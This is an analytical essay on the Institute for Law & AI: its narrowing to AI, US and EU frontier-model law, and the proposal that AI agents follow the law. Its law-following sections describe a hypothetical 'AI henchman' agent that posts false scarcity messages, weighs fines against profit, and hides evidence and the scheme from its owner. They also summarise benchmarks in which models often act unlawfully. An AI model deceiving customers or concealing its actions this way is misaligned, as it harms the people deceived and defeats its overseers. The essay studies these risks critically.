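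Every workstream on LawAI's *Research* page is now about AI, though broader questions may come up within them. The institute's output also seems to have been about AI for some time, since everything LawAI lists from August 2024 to January 2025 concerns it.

By May 2026, LawAI no longer listed some of the project's older work. The nine oldest research articles still listed date from March 2021 to September 2022. Seven are about AI, and the other two are the prize-winning papers by Farber and Phillips-Robins. None is about biological risk, climate, space or animals, and Araújo and Koessler's study of constitutions is not among them.

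LPP seems to have let these programmes lapse without formally closing them. Some related work continued elsewhere, at least for a while. In early 2023, Kaustubh Chaturvedi, who had come to these ideas through LPP, had a grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder, to study litigation strategies in South and Southeast Asia.

### Was the forecast right?

LPP's public report gave no date or probability for transformative AI, so nobody can score the forecast exactly. Whether such AI has arrived by the end of 2026 also depends on how much change counts as transformative. But the decision to turn to AI required only the weaker claim that AI would advance fast enough to make the next few years unusually important, and that claim has held up very well. In August 2026, the institute discussed escaped AI agents with a member of Congress. A few years earlier, those agents would have been a hypothetical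 example in a research agenda.

The timing of new laws supports the decision too. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, followed in July 2025 by a voluntary code to help developers of general-purpose models comply with it. That summer, the US Senate considered a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. An organisation that waited until 2025 to start hiring AI lawyers would have missed the drafting of the Act and most of the work on the code.

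LPP's decision to focus on US law proved only partly right. American companies stayed at the front of the field, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the European code. But the most comprehensive binding rules came from the EU, while much of the American debate was about whether states should be allowed to make rules at all. LPP had said it would keep watching other jurisdictions, and that qualification turned out to be important.

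LawAI's strategy now depends less on any single forecast. For 2026 it emphasises "radical optionality", an approach meant to keep legal and policy choices open because nobody knows how AI will develop. This is sensible, and more cautious than basing the strategy on an expectation of short timelines, as in 2023.

### What did narrowing gain and lose?

LPP had the equivalent of 3.6 full-time researchers in 2022. Divided equally among the agenda's four main areas, that was less than one person per area, not enough to follow a fast-moving bill and write careful scholarship on the same subject. Focusing on AI let LPP build expertise in one area.

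The turn to AI probably also made hiring easier. LPP had said its main bottleneck was a shortage of senior legal researchers who already knew about longtermism or existential risk, but an expert on liability or administrative law can do excellent work on AI without sharing the founders' philosophy.

The organisation's spending rose from about $1.1 million in 2022 to $5.1 million in 2025, and applications for its seasonal fellowships rose from 638 in 2024 to 6,089 in 2025. But AI was attracting money and applicants almost everywhere in those years, so it's hard to say how much of this growth came from the decision to specialise. A broader organisation with a strong AI team might have grown nearly as fast.

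With a broader agenda, the project would also have had other work to continue if AI progress had slowed. It might also have kept a few lawyers working on biological risk, which AI law only partly covers. A rule on testing AI models can reduce the chance that a chatbot helps someone make a virus, but it does nothing to prevent an accident in a badly run laboratory.

A broader objection is that a small community shouldn't decide which risks matter. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions dominate the study of existential risk, and that most people don't share those values. They weren't writing about LPP, but the objection applies to its turn to AI, because the estimates that put AI first came largely from the community they criticise. The turn also weakens the objection, because someone can want AI to be safe and lawful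 without holding any view about the far future. People can therefore support the institute's present mission with far fewer of those assumptions than the old one required.

The turn to AI has done the most harm to the founders' original project of comparing problems before choosing one. LawAI still chooses carefully among AI projects, and its staff ask decision-makers which questions are holding them up. But it no longer has a programme for comparing AI with other problems, so it would be less likely to notice if biological risk became the better use of a lawyer's time.

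## How has the institute worked on AI law in the United States and Europe?

Most of LawAI's policy work addresses narrow questions that people drafting or challenging an AI law must ask. One of the first is which AI systems the law should cover.

### Defining a frontier model

Many legislators want stricter rules for the most advanced models than for a spam filter. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) explains why such rules must define the models they cover. A company that can't tell whether a law covers its model may spend money on duties it doesn't have, or break the law by accident. The paper compares several tests for defining these models, three of which have appeared in legislation.

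Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before they start, and regulators can check it fairly easily. But compute only roughly indicates what a model can do, which in turn only roughly indicates how dangerous it is. As engineers find more efficient methods, equally capable models need less compute and fall below the threshold.

A capability test avoids that problem because it measures what the model can do. But good measurements are hard to design, and nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the test comes too late for rules about training.

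A cost test can exempt developers of cheap models. It becomes outdated in a different way, because as computing gets cheaper, models that use huge amounts of it fall below the cost limit.

A hypothetical example shows the difference. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens would need about 2 × 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer trained it in 2024 for $200 million. Later, better methods produce an equally capable model with a quarter of the compute. A third model uses as much compute as the first, but compute prices have fallen by 70%.

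| Definition | First model: 2 × 10^26, $200m | Efficient model: 5 × 10^25, $50m | Cheap model: 2 × 10^26, $60m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's 2023 executive order, interim test: more than 10^26 | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| California's SB 1047, May 2024 draft: more than 10^26, or as capable as such a model in 2024 | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| SB 1047, final text: more than 10^26 and more than $100 million | Inside | Outside | Outside |
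| EU AI Act: presumption above 10^25 | Inside | Inside | Inside |

The efficient model can do as much harm as the first, but two of the four definitions don't cover it. The EU's lower threshold covers all three models, though over time it will also cover many that are far from the frontier. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, so neither version took effect.

Bullock and colleagues also discuss a test based on what regulators know. US law already treats a chemical as "new" if it isn't on an official list of familiar ones. A similar law could cover unfamiliar AI models and exempt them once regulators understood their risks. This test would stay useful longer than a fixed numerical threshold, but someone would still have to decide when a model had become familiar.

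Any numerical threshold needs updating. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, and ordinary computers soon became fast enough to qualify. The government kept raising the limit until the measure stopped being useful. An agency can usually change a definition faster than Congress can, but the normal process of publishing a proposal and answering comments still takes several months to several years.

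Agencies also have less freedom since *Loper Bright*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court ended the rule that judges must accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In 2010, the Department of Energy decided that "small electric motors" included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small, and the court deferred to the department under the old rule. Today a court would probably decide for itself which reading was better.

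The paper's main practical recommendation is therefore that Congress explicitly authorize an agency to define "frontier model" and update the definition. But authority to change only the compute threshold won't help if compute stops being a good test, and very broad authority might lead a court to rule that Congress had delegated too much power.

The EU has largely dealt with this. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds itself, while SB 53, the law California passed after the veto, requires only an annual reassessment.

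A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models instead of the models. This definition would last longer because a big developer stays big when its methods improve, but a small company with an efficient and dangerous model could escape regulation. SB 53 combines the two approaches. It sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

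### State transparency laws

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and a newer Illinois law have very similar transparency rules. Developers must publish information about each new frontier model and a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work).

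Charlie Bullock, who does much of the institute's writing on state and federal AI law, supports these laws but thinks their potential is limited. Bullock points out in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare, general description of its safety practices, and that California has no realistic way to demand more.

The Illinois law goes further by requiring independent audits, but the AI company chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who asks difficult questions may lose the client to a less demanding one. Bullock thinks the law's vague standards can't prevent this, and that a federal agency with the power to license auditors and write detailed rules could do much better.

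### xAI's trade secrets

xAI is also fighting a separate California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. This includes where the data came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued in December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Its trade-secrets claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without paying for it.

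A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. The Supreme Court accepted in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under this part of the Constitution. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026), written for the institute, explains why xAI would still struggle.

xAI's first argument is that the law takes its secrets outright. To win, it would have to show that the summary itself reveals them. Suppose xAI has a clever secret method for filtering data. It can state that it filters its data without describing the method.

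The second argument is that the law interferes with xAI's property so much that it amounts to a taking. Courts weigh the economic damage, the nature and purpose of the government's action, and whether the company could reasonably have expected legal protection for its secret information. Hattingh doubts that a general summary would do much damage, and he thinks companies in such a young industry should have expected regulation. California's position is weaker for models released since 2022 but before the law existed, because their developers can no longer avoid the duty by staying out of the state.

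In a second commentary for the institute, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries of their training data. If California accepts those, xAI will have to explain why its own summary would reveal so much more.

On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, because xAI hadn't shown that the disclosures threatened any trade secret. Hattingh had identified this weakness in xAI's case in January.

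*AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser 2026), an outside analysis, is less reassuring about future laws. Musser describes a case in which an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their formulas. Hattingh wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had won a trade-secrets case with xAI's first argument. But one of the two judges in the majority in the tobacco case accepted it, though the other relied on the balancing test. The argument therefore has more support than Hattingh's article suggests, and a law requiring disclosure of detailed training methods might well fail.

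Musser recommends letting companies claim compensation through arbitration, which would make a court less likely to strike down a whole statute. SB 53 avoids most of the problem by letting developers redact trade secrets. Hattingh thinks this exemption makes the law easier to defend in court but creates new problems. The redactions also leave the public with less information.

xAI's free-speech argument could do more damage than its property argument. It claims that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. As Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains, much depends on how strictly the appeals court examines the law. California wants a lenient test, xAI wants the strictest one, and the trial judge used a test in between. A broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law as well. The Knight Institute's *xAI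 v. Bonta* (2026) describes its brief in support of the lenient test.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

### The executive order against state laws

The federal government has also tried to get rid of state AI laws. Under the rule of preemption, valid federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it. The Senate considered a moratorium on state AI regulation in summer 2025 but dropped it, and in November Republicans tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill. At the time, Bullock (2025) argued in *AI Federalism* that the division of power over AI between Washington and the states was too complex to settle all at once.

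President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) starts by explaining that a president can't cancel state laws by executive order, a point many headlines missed. The order instead tells federal officials to look for other ways to oppose them.

One way to challenge state AI laws is to sue. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have long inferred that states may not obstruct that trade even when Congress has not acted, a rule known as the dormant commerce clause. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that some state AI laws impose heavy burdens on national companies for little benefit.

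Bullock thinks this argument is weak. In a 2023 case about pork, the Supreme Court largely confined the doctrine to laws that deliberately favour local businesses, and the main state AI laws don't do that. Supporters of the argument prefer a 1970 case in which the court struck down an Arizona rule about where cantaloupes could be packed, because it burdened trade too much. But the court in that case treated safety laws differently. Bullock thinks New York's legislators should decide whether the RAISE Act improves safety enough to justify its costs.

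The law firm Gibson Dunn reached a similar conclusion in *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025). The firm advised companies to watch the Justice Department's lawsuits but considered them unlikely to succeed.

Bullock was more worried about the order's threat to withhold federal broadband grants from states with AI laws that the administration dislikes. Congress had set aside $42.45 billion for the programme. The part at risk is the money that won't go towards building networks, which by one estimate is more than $21 billion. States could argue that Congress never authorised officials to withhold it over AI policy, but the statute lets courts overturn funding decisions only in cases of corruption, fraud or misconduct. Bullock concluded that nobody knew who would win, and that the prospect of waiting years for the money might be enough to discourage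 some states.

Bullock thought the order's other two routes were unlikely to succeed. One relies on the Federal Communications Commission, but the commission regulates telecommunications, and AI isn't a telecommunications service. The other relies on the Federal Trade Commission's power to forbid deception. The administration's theory is that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination forces AI systems to give false answers. Bullock disliked the law but found nothing in it that required them to.

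In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) reports that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's law, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days later, the court blocked enforcement completely. State legislators then advanced a narrower replacement, which the governor was expected to sign.

This shows that a doubtful lawsuit can work if the state has lost interest in defending its statute. Colorado's governor had already supported federal preemption to get rid of the law. The court order doesn't show that Bullock got the law wrong, because it came after the state had agreed to a pause and is therefore weak evidence about the legal arguments.

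### Powers the government already has

In 2024 the institute published a study of existing legal authority for overseeing frontier models. It covers what federal officials could do about a dangerous model without a new statute.

The US government has at least two tools it can use to regulate frontier AI, both designed for other purposes. The Defense Production Act lets the Commerce Department collect information from industry, and the Biden administration tried to use it to make frontier developers report on their models. Export controls let the government restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5, because of concern about the model's hacking abilities. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether.

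Bullock objected that officials had improvised a licensing system from laws that weren't written for AI, on legally questionable grounds and with no fair procedure for the company. He didn't say whether the decision itself was wise. He argued that Congress should create proper powers in advance, and that federal agencies should start building expertise now because they can't acquire it in the middle of a crisis.

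### The Great American AI Act

He meant the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Trahan published for comment in June 2026. It would turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now part of a standards agency, into a small regulator with $100 million a year. Frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to audits by licensed companies. Some of the bill's transparency provisions copy SB 53 almost word for word.

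Bullock called it the best federal proposal so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. It is unclear what happens under the proposal if an auditor finds a company's precautions inadequate. The proposal also protects employees who report illegal conduct, but not those who report a serious danger that is legal. His main objection was that for three years it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

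He would consider the exchange fair if that meant only the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but he thought courts would read it more broadly. For example, a state law might regulate chatbots on paper but require changes that a company could realistically make only while training the underlying model.

*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply on Substack, accuses Bullock of repeatedly writing "AI development" where the bill has "AI model development". Only a few companies train frontier models, while a vast number of people build products with them. The bill also expressly preserves state laws about products and services that use a model after its release. On this reading, most state AI law would survive. For instance, a chatbot company could meet Idaho's child-safety rules with age checks and filters, without retraining a model.

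The critic has the stronger reading of the text, and "sweeping" was too strong a word for this clause. But the clause isn't limited to the three frontier laws. The critic accepts that it would probably cover some rules on training data, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that, according to Trahan's office, it would preempt AB 2013. The hardest cases are laws about products that can be satisfied only by changing the model. Bullock suggests amending the clause to spell out its scope, which would help regardless of who is right.

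Senate negotiators have since considered going further. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Neither proposal seems to have become law, so at the end of 2026 the United States still regulates frontier AI mainly through a few state laws and federal powers that Congress created for other purposes.

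### Europe

The EU has one binding statute, the AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, follow copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The Act exempts some open-source models from some of these requirements. Even if xAI wins its case in California, it will still have to publish a summary in Europe.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), incident reporting and cybersecurity. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to be in this class. Bullock and colleagues point out that the Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, using criteria such as its abilities and number of users. This makes the EU's definition broader than the American ones and harder to avoid by training more efficiently,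 but it also leaves developers below the threshold less certain whether the extra duties will apply to them.

The Act states these duties in general terms, and the voluntary Code of Practice gives developers a more detailed way to show that they comply. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta declined, according to AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*. Meta is still bound by the Act and has to show regulators in some other way that it complies.

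Enforcement is now the more important question, and the institute's EU team focuses on it. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Regulators still have to decide how much a company's signature on the Code should count if its precautions turn out to be poor.

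### Chips for Peace

Neither American nor European law can stop a developer elsewhere from building a dangerous AI system. O'Keefe's Chips for Peace, published in July 2024, proposes an alliance to prevent this. Its name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's plan to share civilian nuclear technology while discouraging its military use.

The United States and its allies control much of the supply chain for advanced AI chips. O'Keefe proposed that they regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and use their control of chips to stop countries outside the arrangement from building dangerous systems. Countries would have a reason to join because members would get benefits they couldn't easily get alone.

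The main difficulty is that this leverage weakens with use. A country that can't buy chips has a strong reason to make its own, as China has been doing, and more efficient training reduces the number of chips it needs. The alliance might therefore have only a few years to persuade the countries that matter most.

Its members would also have to trust the United States to share. The controls on Fable 5 applied to foreign nationals in general, so people in London and Tokyo lost access too. The Great American AI Act would direct US agencies to form alliances with friendly governments on AI research and technical standards, but that would be much more limited cooperation.

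### How much influence has it had?

LawAI describes itself as a "go-to resource" for policymakers, industry and civil society. There is good outside evidence that people in these debates read its work. Lawfare, a widely read publication on law and national security, published both of Bullock's articles on preemption by Congress. The critic who accused him of dropping a word disagreed with him at length but praised his efforts to understand other views.

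It's harder to show that the work changed a law. Bullock reports that Trahan's office signalled it might be willing to fix the problems with audits and whistleblowers. This is the most direct sign that the work influenced a bill, but it is Bullock's own account and doesn't show that his criticism was the reason.

In California, two institute staff members commented in their own names on a draft report by the state's working group on frontier models (Arnold and Bernardo 2025, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*). They praised the draft for recognising that different AI policies need to cover different systems. It is not clear from the comments whether they influenced SB 53.

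The ruling on AB 2013 is some evidence of the institute's sound legal judgement, but not of its influence, because California had every reason to make the same argument itself.

The institute's boldest claim is about its EU team's influence on regulators. It also says that former fellows and other alumni have taken senior roles at institutions including the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Alumni in such roles can help good research get read, but they also have their own views and superiors, so we can't tell from their jobs which decisions the institute affected. A Commission guideline that adopted and cited one of the team's arguments would be much stronger evidence.

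## Can AI systems be made to follow the law?

Most AI laws put duties on companies, but the institute's main long-term research project would put duties on AI systems too. O'Keefe first set out the idea in 2022, in a series of forum posts beginning with *Law-Following AI 1*. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) develop it fully in *Law-Following AI*, arguing that AI agents in high-stakes jobs, above all in government, should refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to.

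An AI agent carries out tasks on a computer, such as negotiating a contract or moving money, without a person approving each step. O'Keefe and his co-authors had in mind future agents that match human experts at all such work, but they thought less capable agents would raise most of the same problems.

### An agent told to raise profits

Suppose a hotel owner tells an AI agent to raise profits. The agent finds that people book faster when the website says "only one room left", so it shows that message even when twenty rooms are free. A human manager who did this on the owner's orders could be personally liable, because employees have no duty to obey unlawful instructions and can't use them as an excuse. But the agent has no money to lose and can't go to prison. The owner never asked it to lie and may not know that it did. Guests could still sue the hotel, but only if someone discovered that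 the message was false.

O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its owner and considers the law only because breaking it could bring penalties. Suppose the false messages earn $400,000 a year but would cost $5 million in fines and damages if anyone proved the deception. If the chance of proof is 5% a year, the expected cost is $250,000 and the henchman goes ahead. At 10%, the expected cost is $500,000 and it stops, unless it can hide the evidence. It might also hide the scheme from the owner, who could then truthfully deny knowing about it.

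A law-following agent would rule out the false message whatever the odds. It would then look for the most profitable lawful option, such as raising prices on busy weekends.

The gap in liability can be wider in government. O'Keefe and his co-authors imagine a prison warden who punishes a prisoner for disrespect by forging a doctor's note to stop the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue. The agent isn't a "person" under the federal civil rights statute, the state may be immune, and the medical staff believed the note was real.

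Human officials can also refuse. A president who wants to kill a rival or stay in power illegally needs soldiers, police and civil servants to go along, and some of them won't. AI agents that simply obeyed would remove that obstacle.

### Loyalty, ethics and law

AI researchers call a system intent-aligned if it does what its user means it to do. They call it value-aligned if it also keeps to ethical limits, which in practice the developer usually chooses. Law-following AI replaces or supplements the developer's ethics with the law. The hotel's agent might behave quite differently under each approach:

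| Possible action | Agent that only obeys a ruthless owner | Agent with the developer's ethics | Law-following agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show a false "only one room left" message | Does it if the profit outweighs the risk | Refuses | Refuses |
| Raise prices for people fleeing a flood, where this is legal | Does it | May refuse | Does it |
| Give guests' names to the police, where the law requires it | Does it if the penalty for refusing is high enough | May refuse | Does it |

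A law-following agent will do some things that many people think are wrong. O'Keefe and his co-authors prefer law anyway, mainly because they see it as more legitimate than a company's values. In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, after Google tuned it to show a range of people. Critics saw the company's politics in the results. A statute at least comes from an elected legislature, people mostly agree on where to find it, and courts settle disputes about what it means.

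A commenter on O'Keefe's 2022 post doubted that law adds much, arguing that an AI system that follows human preferences will obey any obviously good law anyway. That depends on whose preferences the system follows, and the hotel owner's preferences may be the problem. O'Keefe replied that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that ignore it. He also said he had never meant that AI systems should follow every law.

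### Duties without rights

Strictly speaking, an agent can break the law only if the law applies to it. O'Keefe and his co-authors would therefore make AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but not necessarily rights. The law already separates the two for small children, who have rights but few duties. Their paper compares an agent with a knife that could sense it was about to be used for murder and retract its own blade. It would be reasonable to require such a knife to do so.

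Duties without rights have little precedent. The authors acknowledge that slavery is the historical exception, but they reject it as a model. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds a less troubling parallel in existing Spanish law.

Lawyers and computer scientists debated the idea at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. According to the *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), some participants worried that talk of an AI system's duties would draw attention away from its developer. Others thought nobody could fairly decide whether an agent had broken the law unless the agent had some procedural rights, such as a right to counsel or to appeal. The organisers agreed that some rights would probably be necessary, though far fewer than a person has.

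The worry about developers is reasonable, but they would still be responsible under the proposal. The hotel's agent would have duties but wouldn't be fined for breaching them. Those duties would provide a standard for judging its behaviour, and the people who built or deployed it would have to make sure it met that standard.

Many offences also depend on what someone was thinking. In American law, making a false written statement to obtain property is typically a crime only if the person knew it was false or was reckless about it. Can software know anything? There are several ways for a court to deal with this:

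- It could say that the agent "knew" how many rooms were free if that number was in its inputs.
- It could read the agent's written reasoning, though this doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.
- It could use interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model.
- Legislators could drop the mental element for AI agents, and ask only whether a reasonable person with the same information would have expected harm.

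The last option seems best for the hotel, because guests need the message to be true and it doesn't matter to them whether the software had a guilty mind. That option would work less well for offences such as fraud or attempted murder, where intent is much of what separates a crime from an accident.

### Which laws, and what happens in an unclear case?

O'Keefe and his co-authors would start by requiring agents to obey the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law. They don't want agents to obey every law, since it matters much more that an agent never commits murder than that it never jaywalks. They haven't settled on a list, and they are unsure how far the requirement should extend beyond government.

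Even a short list leaves unclear cases. Suppose the hotel has twenty free rooms but lists only one on its website, and the agent is about to write "only one room left on this site". The sentence is true, but a court might still find it misleading.

An agent could rely on its own reading of the statute, but it might reach a very unusual conclusion and act on it thousands of times before anyone objected. The paper favors having the agent predict what a court would decide. US federal judges do something similar when they must apply state law to a question the state's courts haven't answered, estimating how the state's highest court would rule.

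The prediction has to be about the law, though, so an agent mustn't conclude that a plan is legal because it could bribe the judge, destroy the evidence or persuade the president to issue a pardon. Prediction also fails when no court is likely to hear the case, as with many rules that bind the executive branch.

When the agent is unsure, it can ask a human lawyer, but asking every time would make it very slow. It therefore needs a limit on how much legal risk it may take. The paper leaves open what that limit should be, but it could depend on how much harm might result. An agent that saw a 20% chance of breaking the law might go ahead if the worst result was a late filing, but not if someone could die. This would work only if the agent's estimates were reliable, so someone would have to check how often courts found a violation when it had estimated a 20% chance.

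Using law-following AI agents in government raises a further problem, because the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. An agent that could reject these interpretations would be overruling an elected official, but if agents had to accept them, a president could make almost any order lawful by declaring it so. Letting the courts settle the question helps, but a single district judge might then change the behaviour of every government AI agent in the country overnight. O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest that such cases should go first to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country.

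### Training, checking and blame

Developers would train agents to follow the law much as they now train models to avoid harmful answers. People or other AI models rate a model's outputs against written rules, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Some companies have already included obeying the law in those rules. In February 2025, for example, OpenAI's published rules required its models to comply with applicable laws.

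The authors' firmest recommendation is to test agents before a government uses them. An agent that failed to reach a minimum score for lawful behaviour wouldn't get certain jobs, just as the FBI generally won't hire people with felony convictions. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan made the same case to a wider audience in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025).

They are much less sure about private companies. A licensing system could slow innovation and restrict personal freedom, so they also consider milder rules, such as making developers disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably. Legislators could make developers or users liable when a lawless agent causes harm, or let people cancel contracts that such an agent tricked them into signing. Law-following agents could also refuse to deal with any agent without a certificate of good behaviour.

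Some people at the workshop thought ordinary liability could be enough on its own, at least for companies. Others pointed out that companies buy insurance. Insurers can encourage safety only if they know how to price the risk or reduce it, and they don't seem to have managed this with cybersecurity. But few participants disputed that liability would deter AI agents in government less than it deters human officials, and the case for the proposal is strongest in government.

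### Do today's models obey the law?

Models have become very good at legal reasoning, but that doesn't guarantee they will follow the law. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, and by spring 2025 OpenAI's o3 was earning several A+ grades.

In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven models would follow EU law. They wrote 60 harmless requests and turned them into 600 by varying the wording. The requests covered data protection, copyright, competition, discrimination, consumer protection and scientific misconduct. Each model had tools that it could use lawfully or unlawfully. For instance, an agent might be asked to email a hotel's customers with a tool that has a setting for including those who had opted out. Each model tried every request ten times, and a run counted as lawful only if no setting the model chose broke EU law.

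The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully in 55.3% of runs, and the worst, Qwen3 14B, in 38.1%. (The paper's text gives the gap as 27.4 points, but its table shows 17.2.) Bigger models weren't reliably better. Three sizes of Qwen, from smallest to largest, scored 52.7%, 38.1% and 45.1%.

In a second experiment, giving Gemini 2.5 Flash the text of the relevant EU law and telling it to comply made hardly any difference, which was the most surprising result. This suggests that the model's problem wasn't ignorance of the rules, though the experiment covered only one model.

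I'd be careful with the exact percentages, however.

The researchers excluded runs in which a model didn't use the necessary tool, which left only about 30% of runs in the worst-affected category. An agent that stopped to ask whether the customers had opted out would therefore have received no credit. Many of the settings were yes-or-no choices, so a model that ignored the law could still have scored well above zero.

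*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested 11 models released up to December 2025 and compared them with people. The agents had to choose pictures for a commercial web page, merchandise or an investor presentation. They chose from 100 public-domain photographs from the US National Park Service and 100 copyrighted ones from a stock library, matched so that both kinds looked equally good. None had a watermark, so an agent had to read the copyright notice in a file's metadata to find out whether the picture was free to use.

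The researchers gave each task in four versions. One didn't mention copyright, one told the agent to respect it, one said the job was urgent, and one said the job was urgent and told the agent not to worry about licences. In the first version, agents and people chose copyrighted pictures at similar rates. When told to respect copyright, agents broke the rule substantially more often than people did. Time pressure and users who dismissed licensing made models with downloadable weights behave worse, while closed models were less affected.

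An agent that picked a picture at random, without checking, would infringe about half the time, so a violation after the plain request may show carelessness more than a willingness to break the law. A violation after an explicit reminder is harder to excuse, because a free picture was always available and checking took one step.

Both tests used fairly simple tasks, and newer models may do better. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) describes a harder test that turns legal texts, such as the EU's data protection law, into situations where an agent can't easily finish its task without breaking the rules. The test checks every step the agent takes, since an agent can break the law on the way to a result that looks lawful.

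### The wider programme of legal alignment

Law-following AI is now part of a broader field called legal alignment. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, January 2026), to which O'Keefe contributed, defines legal alignment as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. The paper describes three directions for research.

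One approach is to use the content of the law as a target for an AI system's behavior, as law-following AI does. This doesn't require new legislation, because a developer can train an agent to act as if the law on fraud applied to it, whether or not it does. California's SB 53 already uses a similar idea. The risks it covers include a model doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

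The second direction borrows from how lawyers reason when the rules don't give a clear answer. Judges compare a new case with earlier ones, and they have conventions for reading ambiguous texts. A model could apply the same methods to rules that aren't law, such as a developer's written principles. If those principles required the hotel's agent to be "honest" and "helpful", it could look at how people had resolved earlier conflicts between the two.

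The third takes legal relationships as a model for how AI agents should work. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, limits what they may do, sometimes requires them to ask for clarification, and restricts how they delegate work. Under similar rules, the hotel's agent would check with the owner before signing a ten-year contract, and it couldn't get around its limits by giving the job to another agent. This may be the most immediately useful direction, because a company can adopt such rules without settling difficult questions about what the law requires.

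### Treaties and automated compliance

Treaty-following AI applies the same design to international law, so an agent would refuse actions that would breach a treaty. Suppose two countries agreed not to train AI models above a certain size. If their agents ran the data centres and refused to start a larger training run, neither government could easily cheat, even though no court could force either one to comply. O'Keefe and his co-authors mention in a footnote that law-following AI could make treaties cheaper to enforce.

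Each country would have to check the other's agents, which would be difficult because a government could show inspectors its law-following agents and run others in a secret data centre. Treaty-following AI would therefore still need inspections, though it might give inspectors less to watch.

The laws of war show how hard the legal judgements could be. Commanders must not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and nobody has a formula for military advantage. A weapon that applies the rule too loosely will kill civilians unlawfully, while one that applies it too strictly may fail to fire on a lawful target and leave its own side's soldiers exposed. O'Keefe and colleagues also point out in their report on the workshop that the laws of war mostly regulate how armies use weapons, not how engineers design them. They think design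 rules make most sense where an army can't supervise a weapon closely enough during use.

Automated compliance is a broader term for software that checks or carries out legal duties with little human involvement. A company might have a model read the technical documents for an AI product and judge whether the product meets the EU's AI Act. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) compares such judgements with those of legal experts, and reports both promise and limitations. A lawyer can catch errors in these judgements afterwards, but an agent that judges its own actions as it works may have already sent an email or moved money by the time anyone reviews them.

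### Vague laws, foreign laws and bad laws

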